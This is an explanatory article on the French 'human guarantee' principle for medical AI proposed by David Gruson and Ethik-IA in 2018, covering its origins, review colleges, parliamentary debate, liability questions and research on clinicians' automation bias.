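# David Gruson's "garantie humaine" (human guarantee) for medical AI: origins and meaning

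## The proposal by David Gruson and Ethik-IA in early 2018

The human guarantee (in French, *garantie humaine*) is the principle that people must supervise the algorithms that doctors and hospitals use in medical care. A patient or health professional can ask a human doctor to review an algorithm's proposal, and for as long as the algorithm is in use, people keep checking that its proposals are sound.

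The principle comes from France, where David Gruson and a group named Ethik-IA proposed it in early 2018. Medical AI was then mostly software that learns to recognise disease in images. In *Ethics and artificial intelligence in healthcare, towards positive regulation* (2019), an article for the nursing journal *Soins*, Gruson listed radiology, ophthalmology and dermatology as the fields where uses were multiplying. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its first image-recognition algorithm for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

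### Gruson and Ethik-IA

Gruson had advised the Prime Minister on health and run a university hospital, according to a short biography printed with a 2019 interview in the digital magazine Paroles d'Élus. He sat on the management committee of the health chair at Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies, and was an associate professor at the Paris-Descartes medical faculty. He was also chief officer of the Fédération hospitalière de France, the federation of French public hospitals, until September 2017.

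Ethik-IA started that same month, according to Gruson's autumn 2018 op-ed in Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Régulation positive de l’intelligence artificielle en santé*, which calls it an "academic and citizen initiative". He described it to members of parliament as an informal group of health professionals interested in digital questions and people who worked on health algorithms (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 38*, 2018). Its researchers came from digital law, information technology and the social sciences, including geopolitics and the sociology of work. It drew on work already under way at the Sciences Po health chair and at a health law institute at Paris-Descartes. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Ethik IA prône la régulation* reported that one of the group's early requests was for a foundation to support research on the ethical, legal and social aspects of medical AI.

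Ethik-IA's first opportunity came with a government review. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe had asked Cédric Villani, a member of parliament and Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to report on a national strategy for AI. Ethik-IA took part in the review's citizens' consultation, and Villani's team also heard the group in person. According to Gènéthique's *Five key regulations for creating an ethical AI framework* (2018), Gruson predicted after meeting Villani that health would be a priority in the report, but that the fundamental questions would go to a different forum, by which he meant the national debate on bioethics. The report came out at the end of March 2018. When Villani later appeared before the Assemblée nationale, the chairman recalled that it had identified health as one of the most promising sectors.

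### The bioethics revision of 2018

France has a general bioethics law, which covers matters such as assisted reproduction and organ and tissue donation. Parliament passed the first set of rules in 1994 and revised them in 2004 and 2011. The 2011 law committed Parliament to reviewing the whole text again within seven years. *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, a master's thesis in medical ethics (Allouche, 2021), explains that the 2011 law also required a public debate before any reform, the *États généraux de la bioéthique*, run by the CCNE. The CCNE is France's national consultative ethics committee for the life sciences and health, and its opinions do not bind Parliament.

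In 2018 the debate included digital health for the first time. That made the timing very important to Ethik-IA, because a principle raised that spring could become law, and the next revision might be seven years away. Public interest was modest. On the consultation website, 4,152 people took part in the discussion of AI and 2,730 in the one on health data, compared with 17,559 for procreation, according to figures that a witness quoted to the Assemblée nationale.

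Those who did take part expressed views close to Ethik-IA's proposals. They feared that algorithms would dehumanise medicine, asked who would answer for a machine's mistake, and wanted humans to keep control and make the final decision. These views appear in a summary in the CCNE's *Numérique & santé* (2018), the report of a working group on digital technology and health. Gruson led that group with the computer scientist Claude Kirchner, and Ethik-IA's proposals were among the documents it started from. The overlap between the report and Ethik-IA's ideas is therefore poor evidence that others had reached them independently. The public's comments are better evidence of a demand for human control, though participants did not ask for any particular procedure.

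### The five keys

Ethik-IA set out its position in a one-page text, "five keys" for regulating AI and robots in health. Gruson called it a prototype for a framework standard. In brief:

1. **Information and consent.** Patients must know beforehand that their care will involve AI, and the AI must not take the place of their consent.
2. **Human guarantee.** Humans must check the AI's proposals regularly, and a human doctor must be available for a second look.
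3. **Graduated regulation.** The more sensitive the health data, the stricter the rules for processing it in bulk.
4. **Support for the professions.** Professional ethics still apply, and part of the money AI saves should pay for training and for new kinds of job.
5. **Independent supervision.** An outside authority examines whether these principles are being followed and studies the effects of AI on care.

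The human guarantee takes up three sentences, and most of their content lies in the qualifying words.

The proposal begins by requiring those who use AI in health to respect the principle of human guarantee. It does not specify who they are, so a manufacturer, a hospital and a doctor could each conclude that the duty falls on one of the others.

The proposal sets out two means of meeting the obligation. One is a set of procedures for "regular verification – targeted and random" of the care options that the AI proposes. Because verification must be regular, a single test before the product goes on sale is not enough. This matters for software that keeps learning, since its behaviour may change after inspection. Gruson explained the practical reason for combining targeted and random checks to a parliamentary committee in September 2019, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu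 n° 30* (2019). Targeted checks cover cases that meet set criteria, such as medical gravity or known risk factors, while random checks pick up cases that no criterion would have flagged. With targeted checks alone, a hospital would find only the kinds of error it already expected, but a small random sample could easily miss a rare, dangerous error.

The reviewers examine the care options that the system has proposed. The wording does not require anyone to inspect the code or explain how the algorithm reached its result, so a doctor with no training in computing could do the job.

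The other means is a second human look (*deuxième regard*). The key provides for a "capacity" to be used "at the request of a patient or a health professional", so there is no second look unless somebody asks. A patient can ask even when the doctor has no doubts, which is perhaps the most generous feature of the text. But a patient who does not know that an algorithm had a part in the diagnosis has no reason to ask, so this right depends on the duty to inform in the first key. The second look must be "medical", which rules out a nurse or a technician. The last sentence adds that the second doctor may work remotely, by telemedicine.

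The two procedures cover different failures, so a health service with only one of them would leave a fairly obvious gap. Regular checks can reveal that an algorithm has started to go wrong for a whole group of patients, but may do so only after those patients have been treated. The second look protects one patient, perhaps in time to change the treatment, but a single disagreement between a doctor and an algorithm reveals little about how the algorithm performs in general.

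The key does not require a human to approve each proposal before it takes effect, although a reader new to the term "human guarantee" might well assume that it does. Gruson confirmed the narrower reading at the 2019 hearing, where he spoke of supervision at critical points rather than at every stage, for fear of blocking innovation. The key also does not specify how many cases the reviewers should see, how often, or what they should do with an algorithm that fails. Ethik-IA's answer to some of these questions was review panels.

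### Two changes to the law

Gruson thought most of the five keys needed no new legislation. Ethik-IA asked Parliament for only two changes. The first would expand doctors' existing duty to inform patients, so that patients learn before treatment that an algorithm has helped with the diagnosis. The second would state the principle of a human guarantee in law. Gruson cautiously described this principle as allowing "a certain degree of human supervision" over the development of algorithmic medicine.

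For everything else he preferred soft law, meaning good-practice guidance and standards that do not bind the way a statute does. The European Union's data protection regulation had come into force in 2018 on top of several French laws, and Gruson thought France already had one of the world's most sophisticated legal regimes for personal data. He wanted the guidance to develop under the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the public body that assesses health products and issues recommendations on good practice. The HAS already had a legal role in overseeing the software that helps doctors write prescriptions. The national council of the Ordre des médecins, the doctors' professional body, had also called for soft law on digital health in a January 2018 report.

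Gruson also wanted the principle itself stated in general terms, so that hospitals and doctors could work out their own methods. That is reasonable when the technology is changing quickly and nobody has yet tried the methods. But the regular checks and the second look, which give the principle its content, would then be left to guidance. If Parliament had adopted only the two changes as Gruson summarised them, a hospital could have counted almost any human involvement as its "certain degree" of supervision.

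### When the phrase first appeared

*Intelligence artificielle et santé, les propositions d’Ethik A* (2018), a news brief published in Le Quotidien du Médecin on 25 January, is the earliest known dated text to use the term *garantie humaine* in this sense. (The headline omits the "I" from the group's name.) It reports that Ethik-IA wanted to introduce the principle in response to two dangers, total deregulation and excessive caution. It adds that a scheme for "human guarantee telemedicine" would follow within weeks, in partnership with the Société française de télémédecine, the French telemedicine society.

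The brief does not mention the five keys. Its example of the human guarantee is the patient's right to know that an algorithm has contributed to a diagnosis, which differs from the example in the later text. In the five keys, that right is a separate entry, and the human guarantee means the checks and the second look. Either the journalist simplified or Ethik-IA was still deciding what the term covered.

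Gruson twice gives February 2018 as the release date of the five keys in the same article, but the annex to the CCNE working group's report reproduces them under the date of March 2018. The difference matters little, because the wording of the human guarantee is the same in both versions apart from an abbreviation. The later date may reflect when the text became widely known. The trade news service Hospimédia covered the keys on 27 March, in the week of Villani's report, and the CCNE had sent the working group its mission letter on 22 March.

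Allouche writes that Ethik-IA introduced the principle earlier, in 2017. That is possible, since the group was active from September and took part in Villani's consultation. But for the date Allouche cites an article that Gruson published in August 2019, and the thesis otherwise relies on material from Ethik-IA and a video call with Gruson in May 2021. All of this is recollection by the people who made the proposal. Until a document from 2017 turns up, January 2018 is the safer date for the phrase, though the idea plausibly dates from 2017.

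In the same conversation, Gruson said the idea came from a thriller he was writing, *S.A.R.R.A.*, which appeared in 2018. In the novel, an artificial intelligence produces vaccines under the threat of an epidemic. He felt that no reader would believe in such a machine without some human supervision, so he added it. People who read the draft then told him that this supervision was of legal interest. He gave this account three or four years after the event, but it fits the chronology.

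The wish to keep humans in charge is older than Ethik-IA. As Allouche notes, France's data protection act of 1978 bars basing decisions with legal effects on a person solely on automated processing. In 2017 the CNIL, the data protority authority, published a report on algorithms with a title about how humans can keep the upper hand. That December the think tank Terra Nova published *La santé à l’heure de l’intelligence artificielle* (2017), which shares Gruson's concern that heavy French regulation would hand the market to the United States and China. Its approach to human control was to hold doctors liable for their use of an algorithm unless the machine itself had a defect, so that a human would take the blame after something had gone wrong. Ethik-IA seems to have originated the name and the combination of routine checks with a second look on request.

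English translations of the name vary. The English abstract of Gruson's article uses "Human Guarantee", while Allouche's abstract uses "human oversight", the term the European Commission used in its draft AI regulation of April 2021.

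## A second opinion for the patient and a review panel for the system

The five keys include a second human opinion on request and regular checks of an algorithm's proposals, but they don't specify how a hospital would organise either. Gruson supplied most of the detail later, at two parliamentary hearings and in his article for *Soins*. A patient who needed an immediate answer would get a specialist's opinion, remotely if necessary. He also proposed a standing panel that would check the algorithm by rereading old files.

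### Human guarantee telemedicine

In October 2018, Gruson described to the Assemblée nationale how the scheme planned with the Société française de télémédecine would work. An algorithm proposes a treatment that fits a patient's clinical picture. The patient's doctor then asks a more specialised doctor for a second opinion, which helps the first doctor step back from the proposal. In *Soins*, Gruson said the doctor asks because of doubt about the algorithm's solution.

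Suppose a general practitioner photographs the retina of a patient with diabetes and the software finds no disease, but the patient has noticed blurred vision and doubts the result. The GP sends the photograph and the medical history to an ophthalmologist in another town for a second opinion. The GP presumably still makes the decision, since Gruson presented the second opinion as an aid to the first doctor's judgement. He did not explain what should happen if the two doctors disagree, or whether the specialist should see the algorithm's answer before forming a view. A specialist who already knows the answer may simply agree with it.

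Little of this was new to medicine. Second opinions already existed, as Gruson acknowledged, and so did telemedicine, although by his account it had a legal framework for ten years before the 2018 social security budget provided a workable way to pay for it. Seeking a second opinion only in cases of doubt keeps the cost down, but it misses errors that look plausible to both doctor and patient. Doctors who are used to a reliable algorithm may also doubt it less than they should.

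Gruson also saw an export market for French specialists' expertise. He expected diagnosis by algorithm to become the norm eventually, reducing demand for human diagnosis. French specialists could then check algorithms for health systems abroad, and national or international standards might require such checks at regular intervals. A specialist working under those rules would inspect the algorithm as well as advise on a patient, so the role would overlap with that of the review panel.

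Human guarantee telemedicine seems to have remained largely a proposal. In July 2024, Terra Nova (2024) still recommended supporting it and a teleradiology equivalent, with a traceable protocol for the specialists' checks. No figures were found on how many patients or doctors have asked for a second opinion. Doctors may be asking colleagues about AI results every day without calling it human guarantee telemedicine.

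### The human guarantee college

The review panel, or human guarantee college (*collège de garantie humaine*), reviews past cases. Its members are doctors, other care staff and patient representatives, and it can serve one hospital or a whole territory. In 2019, Gruson gave the Assemblée nationale the example of the Pitié-Salpêtrière, a large teaching hospital in Paris. Every two or three months, the college would take 20 or 30 files that staff had handled with AI, some targeted and others chosen at random. For each file, the members would ask what they would have done without the AI.

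They would then compare their answer with what happened and report any harm or worrying difference. Over several meetings, the hospital would build up a record of how the algorithm behaves.

Gruson compared an algorithm to his car, saying he did not really know how the car worked but could tell when it did not. The comparison slightly overstates how easily the review panel can notice an algorithm's errors. A driver can see that a car will not start, but a scan with a missed tumour can look like a healthy scan until the disease progresses.

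In 2018 Gruson also gave the college the wider task of judging whether doctors were leaving decisions to the algorithm, whether patients' consent was becoming a formality, and whether the system was neglecting individuals for the sake of the majority. Files are a poor source for the first two questions because they record what the doctor decided but seldom how much thought went into it. The nurses and patient representatives may be more useful than the doctors on these questions, because they can say how staff use the system and what patients are told about it.

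### Critical points and quality control

Gruson returned to the idea of critical points in 2022, when he told a dental conference that it would be counterproductive to have a dentist supervise every step the AI takes. In the retina example, a critical point might be the moment when the software clears a patient who has symptoms.

He left hospitals to identify the points case by case instead of offering a general list. Ethik-IA had tried to identify such points for genomic data with Imagine, a genetic disease institute at the Necker hospital in Paris. In *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé* (2022), Gruson added that professionals, patients and designers should choose the points together. Including designers is sensible because they know where their software is fragile, but they also have an interest in a short list, and anything left off it goes unsupervised.

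Gruson also distinguished technical control from quality control. When he ran a university hospital and bought an MRI scanner, he took medical advice and made sure that the manufacturer had carried out the technical checks required before sale. Those checks can go deep into the code, and the manufacturer must guarantee to repeat them. Quality control examines whether the data going in are medically relevant and come from patients who consented, and whether the algorithm remains effective in use. The college is part of quality control. Gruson thought that people who demanded publication of the source code were confusing the two kinds of control. He argued that publication would not help a patient and that a less ethical competitor could take the code.

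Serge Uzan, vice-president of the national council of the Ordre des médecins, told the 2019 hearing about algorithms from across the Atlantic that were tested on American women, whose diet and past treatments differ from those of European women. Such a product could pass every technical check and still perform badly in a French hospital, where a local college might notice the problem.

At the same hearing, a member of parliament asked whether the college could help certify algorithms. Gruson thought European case law probably ruled out any national authorisation on top of the CE marking, which a medical device needs to be sold in Europe. If so, a college can monitor a product once a hospital has it but cannot keep it off the market.

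### What a sample of 30 files can reveal

Gruson did not explain why 20 or 30 files would be enough. The following illustrative arithmetic does not come from him or Ethik-IA.

If a share *p* of all cases contains an error, the chance that *n* files are all free of error is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This assumes that the college draws its files at random from a large number of cases and that the reviewers recognise every error. Thirty files every two months make 180 a year, and 20 files every three months make 80.

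| Share of cases with an error | One meeting, 30 files | One year, 80 files | One year, 180 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 8% | 16% |
| 1% | 26% | 55% | 84% |
| 5% | 79% | 98% | over 99% |

A single meeting will probably catch an error that affects one patient in twenty, but it will miss an error that affects one in a hundred about three times out of four. Over a year, the busier schedule has a fairly good chance of catching the rarer error, but by then an algorithm that has handled 10,000 patients will have made it 100 times.

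The second assumption is optimistic. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they read, the 84% falls to about 59%. Even thirty files without an error are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about 9.5%. The sample is also poor at detecting gradual deterioration, which is one of the college's main purposes. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the chance of seeing an error at a given meeting rises only from 26% to 45%.

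Selecting files by risk can improve these odds considerably. Suppose doctors can identify a tenth of cases as high-risk, and half of all errors occur among them. If the overall error rate is 1%, the rate in the high-risk group is 5%, and reviewing 30 of its files gives a 79% chance of finding at least one error. But if the criteria are wrong and most errors are elsewhere, targeting can do worse than random selection. The error rate among the selected files is also a poor guide to the rate for all patients.

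Deciding what counts as an error is also a problem, because the college finds out what its members would have done, and doctors are sometimes wrong. An algorithm that detects tumours too small for a radiologist to spot will disagree with the college in the cases where it is most useful. If an algorithm was trained on doctors' past decisions, it may repeat their mistakes, and the college will then agree with it and miss them. A disagreement is therefore a reason to look further, for instance at a biopsy or at how the illness developed.

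### The dental college

The best-documented college is in dentistry. The Union française pour la santé bucco-dentaire (UFSBD), an oral health association, runs a prevention programme called Oralien in care homes and homes for people with disabilities. Staff photograph residents' mouths with a smartphone, usually every six months. Software from the French company DentalMonitoring analyses the pictures and combines the results with a questionnaire. The staff and the resident's dentist or doctor then receive a report with recommendations. In a timeline of its milestones, UFSBD (2026) includes the creation of a human guarantee college for devices with AI.

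At a conference in October 2022, Gruson explained how the college works (proceedings in UFSBD, *Prévention bucco-dentaire et handicap, la e-santé un véritable atout !*, 2023). The organisers draw files at random from DentalMonitoring's records and remove the traces of the AI's involvement. Dentists appointed by UFSBD then review the files with a standard grid, and the college examines the differences between their findings and the AI's. Removing the AI's answer improves on the original description, because the reviewers cannot defer to an answer they have not seen. However, Gruson mentioned only dentists as reviewers, while the original plan also included nurses and patient representatives.

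By then the college had carried out five reviews, and Gruson called the results very reassuring for the system. Discussions with DentalMonitoring had also led to corrective action on some side issues, including one involving Viscogel, a soft lining material for dentures. Some corrections concerned the professionals, since the reviews can reveal a need for more training.

Gruson did not give the number of files, the rate of disagreement or the number of errors, so "reassuring" is hard to interpret. Even if each of the five reviews had covered 30 files and found no errors, the true error rate could still have been about 2%. He was also assessing a method he had invented and his own organisation applied. The change prompted by the reviews is better evidence than the overall verdict, because it suggests that the college found something specific and the manufacturer responded.

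Benoît Perrier of UFSBD drew a different lesson from the reviews. He said that professionals facing a patient sometimes go too far and take a "belt and braces" approach, while the AI makes the right recommendation. That is plausible, and a college that made dentists reconsider their habits would be useful. But Perrier did not explain how the reviewers had established that the AI was right. The same disagreements could be cases where the dentists were right and the software recommended too little.

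The director of two homes in the Oralien programme told the conference that oral hygiene and care had improved for about 30 of 34 residents in one home and 22 of 25 in the other. These figures reflect the whole programme, which includes staff training and closer attention to brushing, so they cannot isolate the review panel's contribution.

### Other colleges and the 2023 label

Gruson told the same conference that the dental pilot had grown into 11 schemes in different specialties. There were still 11 in early 2023, when French Healthcare's *The Digital Medical Hub of the AP-HP and Ethik IA launch* (2023) listed oral health, radiology, ophthalmology, genomics and the monitoring of drug side effects among their fields. It called the schemes "ecosystems", which could mean anything from a working panel to a partnership that intends to set one up. The published descriptions do not give the number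 of panels that had met.

The Société française de radiologie endorsed the college as a practical model in a statement that Hospitalia published in May 2023. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the society also pointed to Drim France IA, an association that assesses AI products for detecting fractures and reading mammograms. These assessments help radiologists choose products, but they do not replace a review of what happens to patients in a particular hospital.

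The evidence from cancer centres is an AI strategy that Unicancer (2024), the federation of French cancer centres, prepared with Ethik-IA. The strategy includes compliance with the human guarantee, which commits Unicancer to the principle but not necessarily to using a college.

The Saint-Joseph hospital in Paris came closer. Gruson said in 2022 that it was planning a college to cover AI in emergency care, pharmacy and radiology. Sharing one panel would leave fewer files for each department. If 180 files a year were divided equally, each department would have 60, and its chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1% of files would fall to about 45%. Fondation Hôpital Paris Saint-Joseph's *Charte éthique pour l'utilisation de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025) commits the hospital to transparency, fairness and safety. It is unclear whether the college ever started work.

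The Assistance publique – Hôpitaux de Paris (AP-HP), the public hospital group for the Paris region, used a conformity label instead. Its offshoot, the Digital Medical Hub, launched the label for the human guarantee on 1 February 2023 with Ethik-IA, which had become a company in 2019. The label was to apply to all the health innovations the hub was developing within AP-HP and serve as a model for other hospitals. Gruson did not expect it to be a heavy burden. He told French Healthcare that most French firms already had some form of supervision and needed to strengthen it, formalise it and keep a record that a regulator could audit.

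An audit trail lets people check that an algorithm's work was reviewed, but it does not establish that the reviews or the algorithm were any good. The membership of the colleges had also changed. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* (2023) described them as bringing together suppliers, users and patient representatives. A supplier that sits on a college can correct a fault quickly, as DentalMonitoring apparently did, but it also helps judge its own product.

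No published results have turned up for the label, such as the number of products that received it or failed. For the colleges, no figures have turned up on cases reviewed, errors found or harm avoided, apart from Gruson's account of the five dental reviews, which contains no error rate.

Meanwhile, the use of AI has spread well beyond a handful of pilots. A guide by HAS and CNIL (2026) cites a July 2025 survey by the Fédération hospitalière de France, in which 65% of the 110 participating public hospitals were already using AI in their work. UFSBD (2026) still presents itself as a pioneer of human supervision, with a framework going back to 2019. Hospital certification is less ambitious but may have more influence on hospitals in general. According to HAS's *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'IA en contexte de soins* (2025), the certification criteria now cover digital tools, and inspectors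 look for an inventory of the technology, a structured way of choosing it, information for patients and a process for checking the quality of results. A human guarantee college could provide this quality check, but a hospital could probably also do it with an ordinary departmental audit, with no patient representatives present.

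## How Gruson justified the principle before Parliament

On 23 October 2018, Gruson explained to an Assemblée nationale fact-finding mission on the bioethics law why medical AI needed a human guarantee. Only three members attended, including the rapporteur, Jean-Louis Touraine, a professor of medicine who had often discussed the subject with Gruson.

Gruson ranked the ethical problems in a three-level pyramid, from most to least pressing. At the top he put too little use of data and AI, then rules so strict that patients would turn to foreign products, and last the risks of AI itself. This order is unusual for someone proposing a safeguard, and it explains why he asked for so little legislation.

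### Too little use of data and AI

Gruson's main example was chronic kidney failure. Patients whose kidneys have stopped working need a transplant or dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. He said French payment rules overvalued dialysis in specialised centres at the expense of home dialysis and transplants, which are often better for the patient. Dialysis in a centre takes three sessions a week and disrupts work and family life. Gruson had helped Renaloo, a patients' association, warn about the problem.

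As a remedy, Gruson proposed that officials compare the number of people with kidney failure in each part of the country with the share who get home dialysis or a transplant, and look into the areas where few do. This needed no advanced AI. He argued that failures like this were already harming patients, while the dangers of medical AI were mostly potential. In his view, a law that slowed the use of health data would therefore have an "opportunity cost".

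The example is weaker than it looks. *Numérique & santé* (2018), the CCNE report by the working group that Gruson led with Kirchner, says that France's public audit office had identified the faults in the payment system in 2015. The faults were still there three years later, so by then the main obstacle was probably the payment rules themselves. The working group thought wider use of data would have exposed the problem sooner. That may be true, but a duty to check diagnostic algorithms would not prevent anyone from comparing regional statistics.

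Better evidence for Gruson's first level has appeared since. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, with a four-week break in between. They were right in 91.7% of readings with the AI and 83.2% without it, so they made about twice as many errors on their own. If ordinary hospitals get similar results, withholding a good system harms patients. But the benefit depends on the system being good, which is also a reason to check it.

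Gruson was willing to relax consent requirements so that more data could be used. For the Health Data Hub, a national platform then in preparation, he suggested that the law might presume patients' consent to sharing their data, as it already did for organ donation.

### Rules that send patients abroad

To illustrate the second level, Gruson imagined a GP who suspects diabetic retinopathy and wants to refer the patient to an ophthalmologist. The patient instead asks for the photograph of the retina and emails it to an American company whose algorithm is supposed to be extremely reliable. France's ethical rules do not apply to that algorithm. Gruson added that wealthier patients would find this easier to do, which would threaten the solidarity on which French social security is based.

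But this patient goes to the American company because its product is good. Gruson needed to show that strict rules were keeping French companies from offering an equivalent, but he gave no example. He also told the hearing that France was too far behind to compete with the makers of general-purpose AI. He wanted it to concentrate on specialities such as radiology and cancer care, with French algorithms that could plug into systems designed elsewhere. On that view, French doctors and patients would use foreign general-purpose tools however light the law was. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that clinicians increasingly turn to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for help with diagnosis.

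The argument works better as a reason to limit how burdensome a safeguard is. A patient who emails a photograph abroad gets neither a French doctor's second look nor a review panel's protection, so a rule that drives many patients away may protect fewer people than a lighter one.

### The risks of the algorithm itself

Gruson worried about gradual changes that people might not notice because the technology worked so well. He regarded the idea of machines dominating humans as science fiction.

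One risk Gruson raised was that doctors would stop making decisions themselves. If an algorithm proposes a treatment with 99% certainty, based on hundreds of thousands of cases, the doctor is legally free to disagree but in practice may simply approve it.

Patients' consent could weaken similarly. Gruson compared it to watching Netflix, which offers him a series that 99% of viewers liked and predicts his taste better the more he watches. He can always refuse, but he has to make an effort to remember what he is missing. The comparison explains the habit well but understates the medical problem, because a viewer soon notices that a series is dull, while a patient may never learn that another treatment would have suited them better.

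The CCNE working group pointed out that doctors had faced this difficulty before, with clinical guidelines. Around 1990 David Eddy, who wrote about designing such guidelines, argued that doctors must allow for uncertainty and for differences in what patients want.

Gruson proposed two practical aids to consent for inclusion in good-practice guidance. Doctors could seek consent in stages, and ask early about options that might never arise, because an algorithm can move from one option to the next very quickly. Vulnerable patients could have help from a *personne de confiance*, a trusted person whom French law already lets patients name. The second idea seems stronger, because asking a sick person to agree in advance to a list of possible treatments could easily become the formality that Gruson feared.

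His last worry was that the system would sacrifice the individual to the average. He described machine learning as a process that discards outliers, meaning data far from the central value, and said that in medicine the outliers are individual patients. This is imprecise. Training usually adjusts a model to make its average error over many cases small, although people who prepare the data do sometimes remove outliers. Even when unusual patients stay in the data, they have little effect on that average. If 1% of patients have an unusual form of a disease, a model can be wrong about all of them and still be right about 99% of patients overall.

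The working group made the point more soundly by asking how far results obtained on groups apply to one person, which is an old question in epidemiology. The question applies to any statistical method, whether or not anyone has removed outliers. Gruson's own example illustrates a different problem. He imagined a system that stops offering a very expensive treatment to patients at the end of life because the money would do more good elsewhere. A system would do that only if its designers had made cost part of its objective, or if it had learned from doctors who were already rationing care.

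### A short law and no new regulator

Gruson's first two levels are reasons to avoid heavy regulation, and the third is a reason to have some. He expected the harm to develop slowly, so he wanted people to supervise algorithms while hospitals were using them. Parliament would add only the duty to inform patients and the principle of a human guarantee. He reminded members that hardly any other country had legislated on the subject, so a French law that worked might become a model abroad.

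Gruson rejected the popular demand to publish source code. He doubted that it would help patients, and he thought it made no sense as an investment because a company would hardly spend millions of euros on an algorithm and then give it away. That is a fair objection to publication, but there are other ways to scrutinize an algorithm, such as having an independent inspector examine the code in confidence. Kirchner gave transparency more weight at the Assemblée nationale hearing of September 2019. He called it fundamental to know who builds and maintains an algorithm, and wanted experts to be able to audit such systems.

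Gruson also opposed creating a new authority for the ethics of algorithms. He expected it to cover too many sectors and take too long to start work, and said that even a six-month delay could do France irreparable harm. He offered no evidence for this, and hospitals could presumably have kept using approved products in the meantime. He preferred guidance under the HAS, with private organisations doing much of the work and a "quality guarantor" working alongside each user.

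A guarantor has a conflict of interest if its income depends on the organisations it checks. Ethik-IA had no funding in 2018, but it later became a company in this market.

### Who pays when a learning system causes harm

Gruson thought existing law could deal with most injuries. If an algorithm or robot causes harm in normal use, the doctor or hospital using it is liable. If it malfunctions, the producer is liable under France's 1998 law on defective products, which implemented a 1985 European directive. In December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice had classed software that helps doctors prescribe as a medical device. Gruson expected other medical algorithms to be classed the same way, making their producers liable for defects.

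He conceded that the 1998 law leaves one gap. It excuses a producer for a defect that scientific knowledge could not have revealed when the product went on sale. An algorithm that continues to learn may become very different from the version sold. The producer could then argue that the defect was undetectable at the time of sale, and the victim would get no compensation.

Gruson played this down because no such injury was known. The working group's report describes the possibility of such harm as "not at all theoretical", though it cites no case. Gruson and the working group both thought the solution should be European. Gruson suggested a no-fault scheme, perhaps funded by insurers or the state, in which victims would not have to prove that anyone had made a mistake. He said a special French regime would isolate the country and put innovators at a disadvantage. In 2019 he added that a review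 panel could help control the risk by monitoring how an algorithm changes. Such monitoring might prevent some injuries, but it would not compensate victims.

Two days after Gruson's hearing, the same mission heard nearly the opposite view from Cyrille Dalmont, a lawyer and associate researcher at the Institut Thomas More, a think tank. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 52* (2018), Dalmont said that none of the existing liability regimes would withstand close analysis. He feared that victims would have to pursue one party after another and that, in the end, nobody would be held liable. He wanted every medical AI or robot to be attached to a named specialist and that specialist's insurance. He also thought that the state should set limits and that companies should not regulate themselves.

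Dalmont did not work through a case to show where the existing regimes fail, so his general claim is hard to assess. But Dalmont's proposal is better for the patient on the gap that Gruson admitted, because the patient would know from the start whose insurer to approach. Its weakness is that a doctor might have to answer for a fault that only the manufacturer could have found. Uzan, the vice-president of the Ordre des médecins, made a similar complaint about the draft law in 2019. He said that he did not object to responsibility but wanted the means to exercise it, and that doctors often would not understand the algorithm.

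### Doctors who defer to the machine

The main objection to Gruson's scheme is that doctors may approve whatever an algorithm proposes, a tendency researchers call automation bias. If they do, their supervision guarantees little.

Gruson compared an algorithm to a car, whose driver can tell when it has failed. This comparison does not cover errors that nobody notices. Automation bias makes such errors more likely, because the doctor who should notice them has already seen a convincing wrong answer. At the same hearing, Uzan's solution was to train doctors well in medical school, which would leave "no risk" that data alone would come to guide medicine.

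A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives reason to doubt this. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

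| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The trial was small and used fictitious cases. It also had no group working without AI, so it could not test whether bad advice was worse than no advice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, did make that comparison, with 259 clinicians in nine US states. They chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using descriptions based on 45 real cases. Each clinician assessed three cases without AI and then six with it. For conditions where the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong, clinicians chose correctly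 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the prediction. Tiredness may explain part of the drop, since everyone did the unaided cases first.

In a second group, the researchers hid the harmful predictions and displayed a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician. Accuracy recovered only partly, and clinicians more often failed to give a treatment the patient needed. Perhaps some took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

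Given these findings, a second look on request is a weaker safeguard, because someone has to doubt the algorithm before asking for one. Patients can ask too, but most are less able than the doctor to spot a mistake.

Seniority does not solve the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell less far, from 82.3% to 45.5%. Gruson's more specialised doctor would probably do better than a beginner, but could still be badly misled after seeing the algorithm's answer. The specialist can also mislead the first doctor. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent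 Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human.

It may help if doctors form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists were reluctant to accept an AI's suggestion when it contradicted their initial assessment, and clear automation bias occurred only about 7% of the time. They were just as reluctant when the AI was right, so this protection can also lead doctors to reject correct suggestions. They also relied more on the AI under time pressure, which is worrying for a remote specialist with a long queue of cases.

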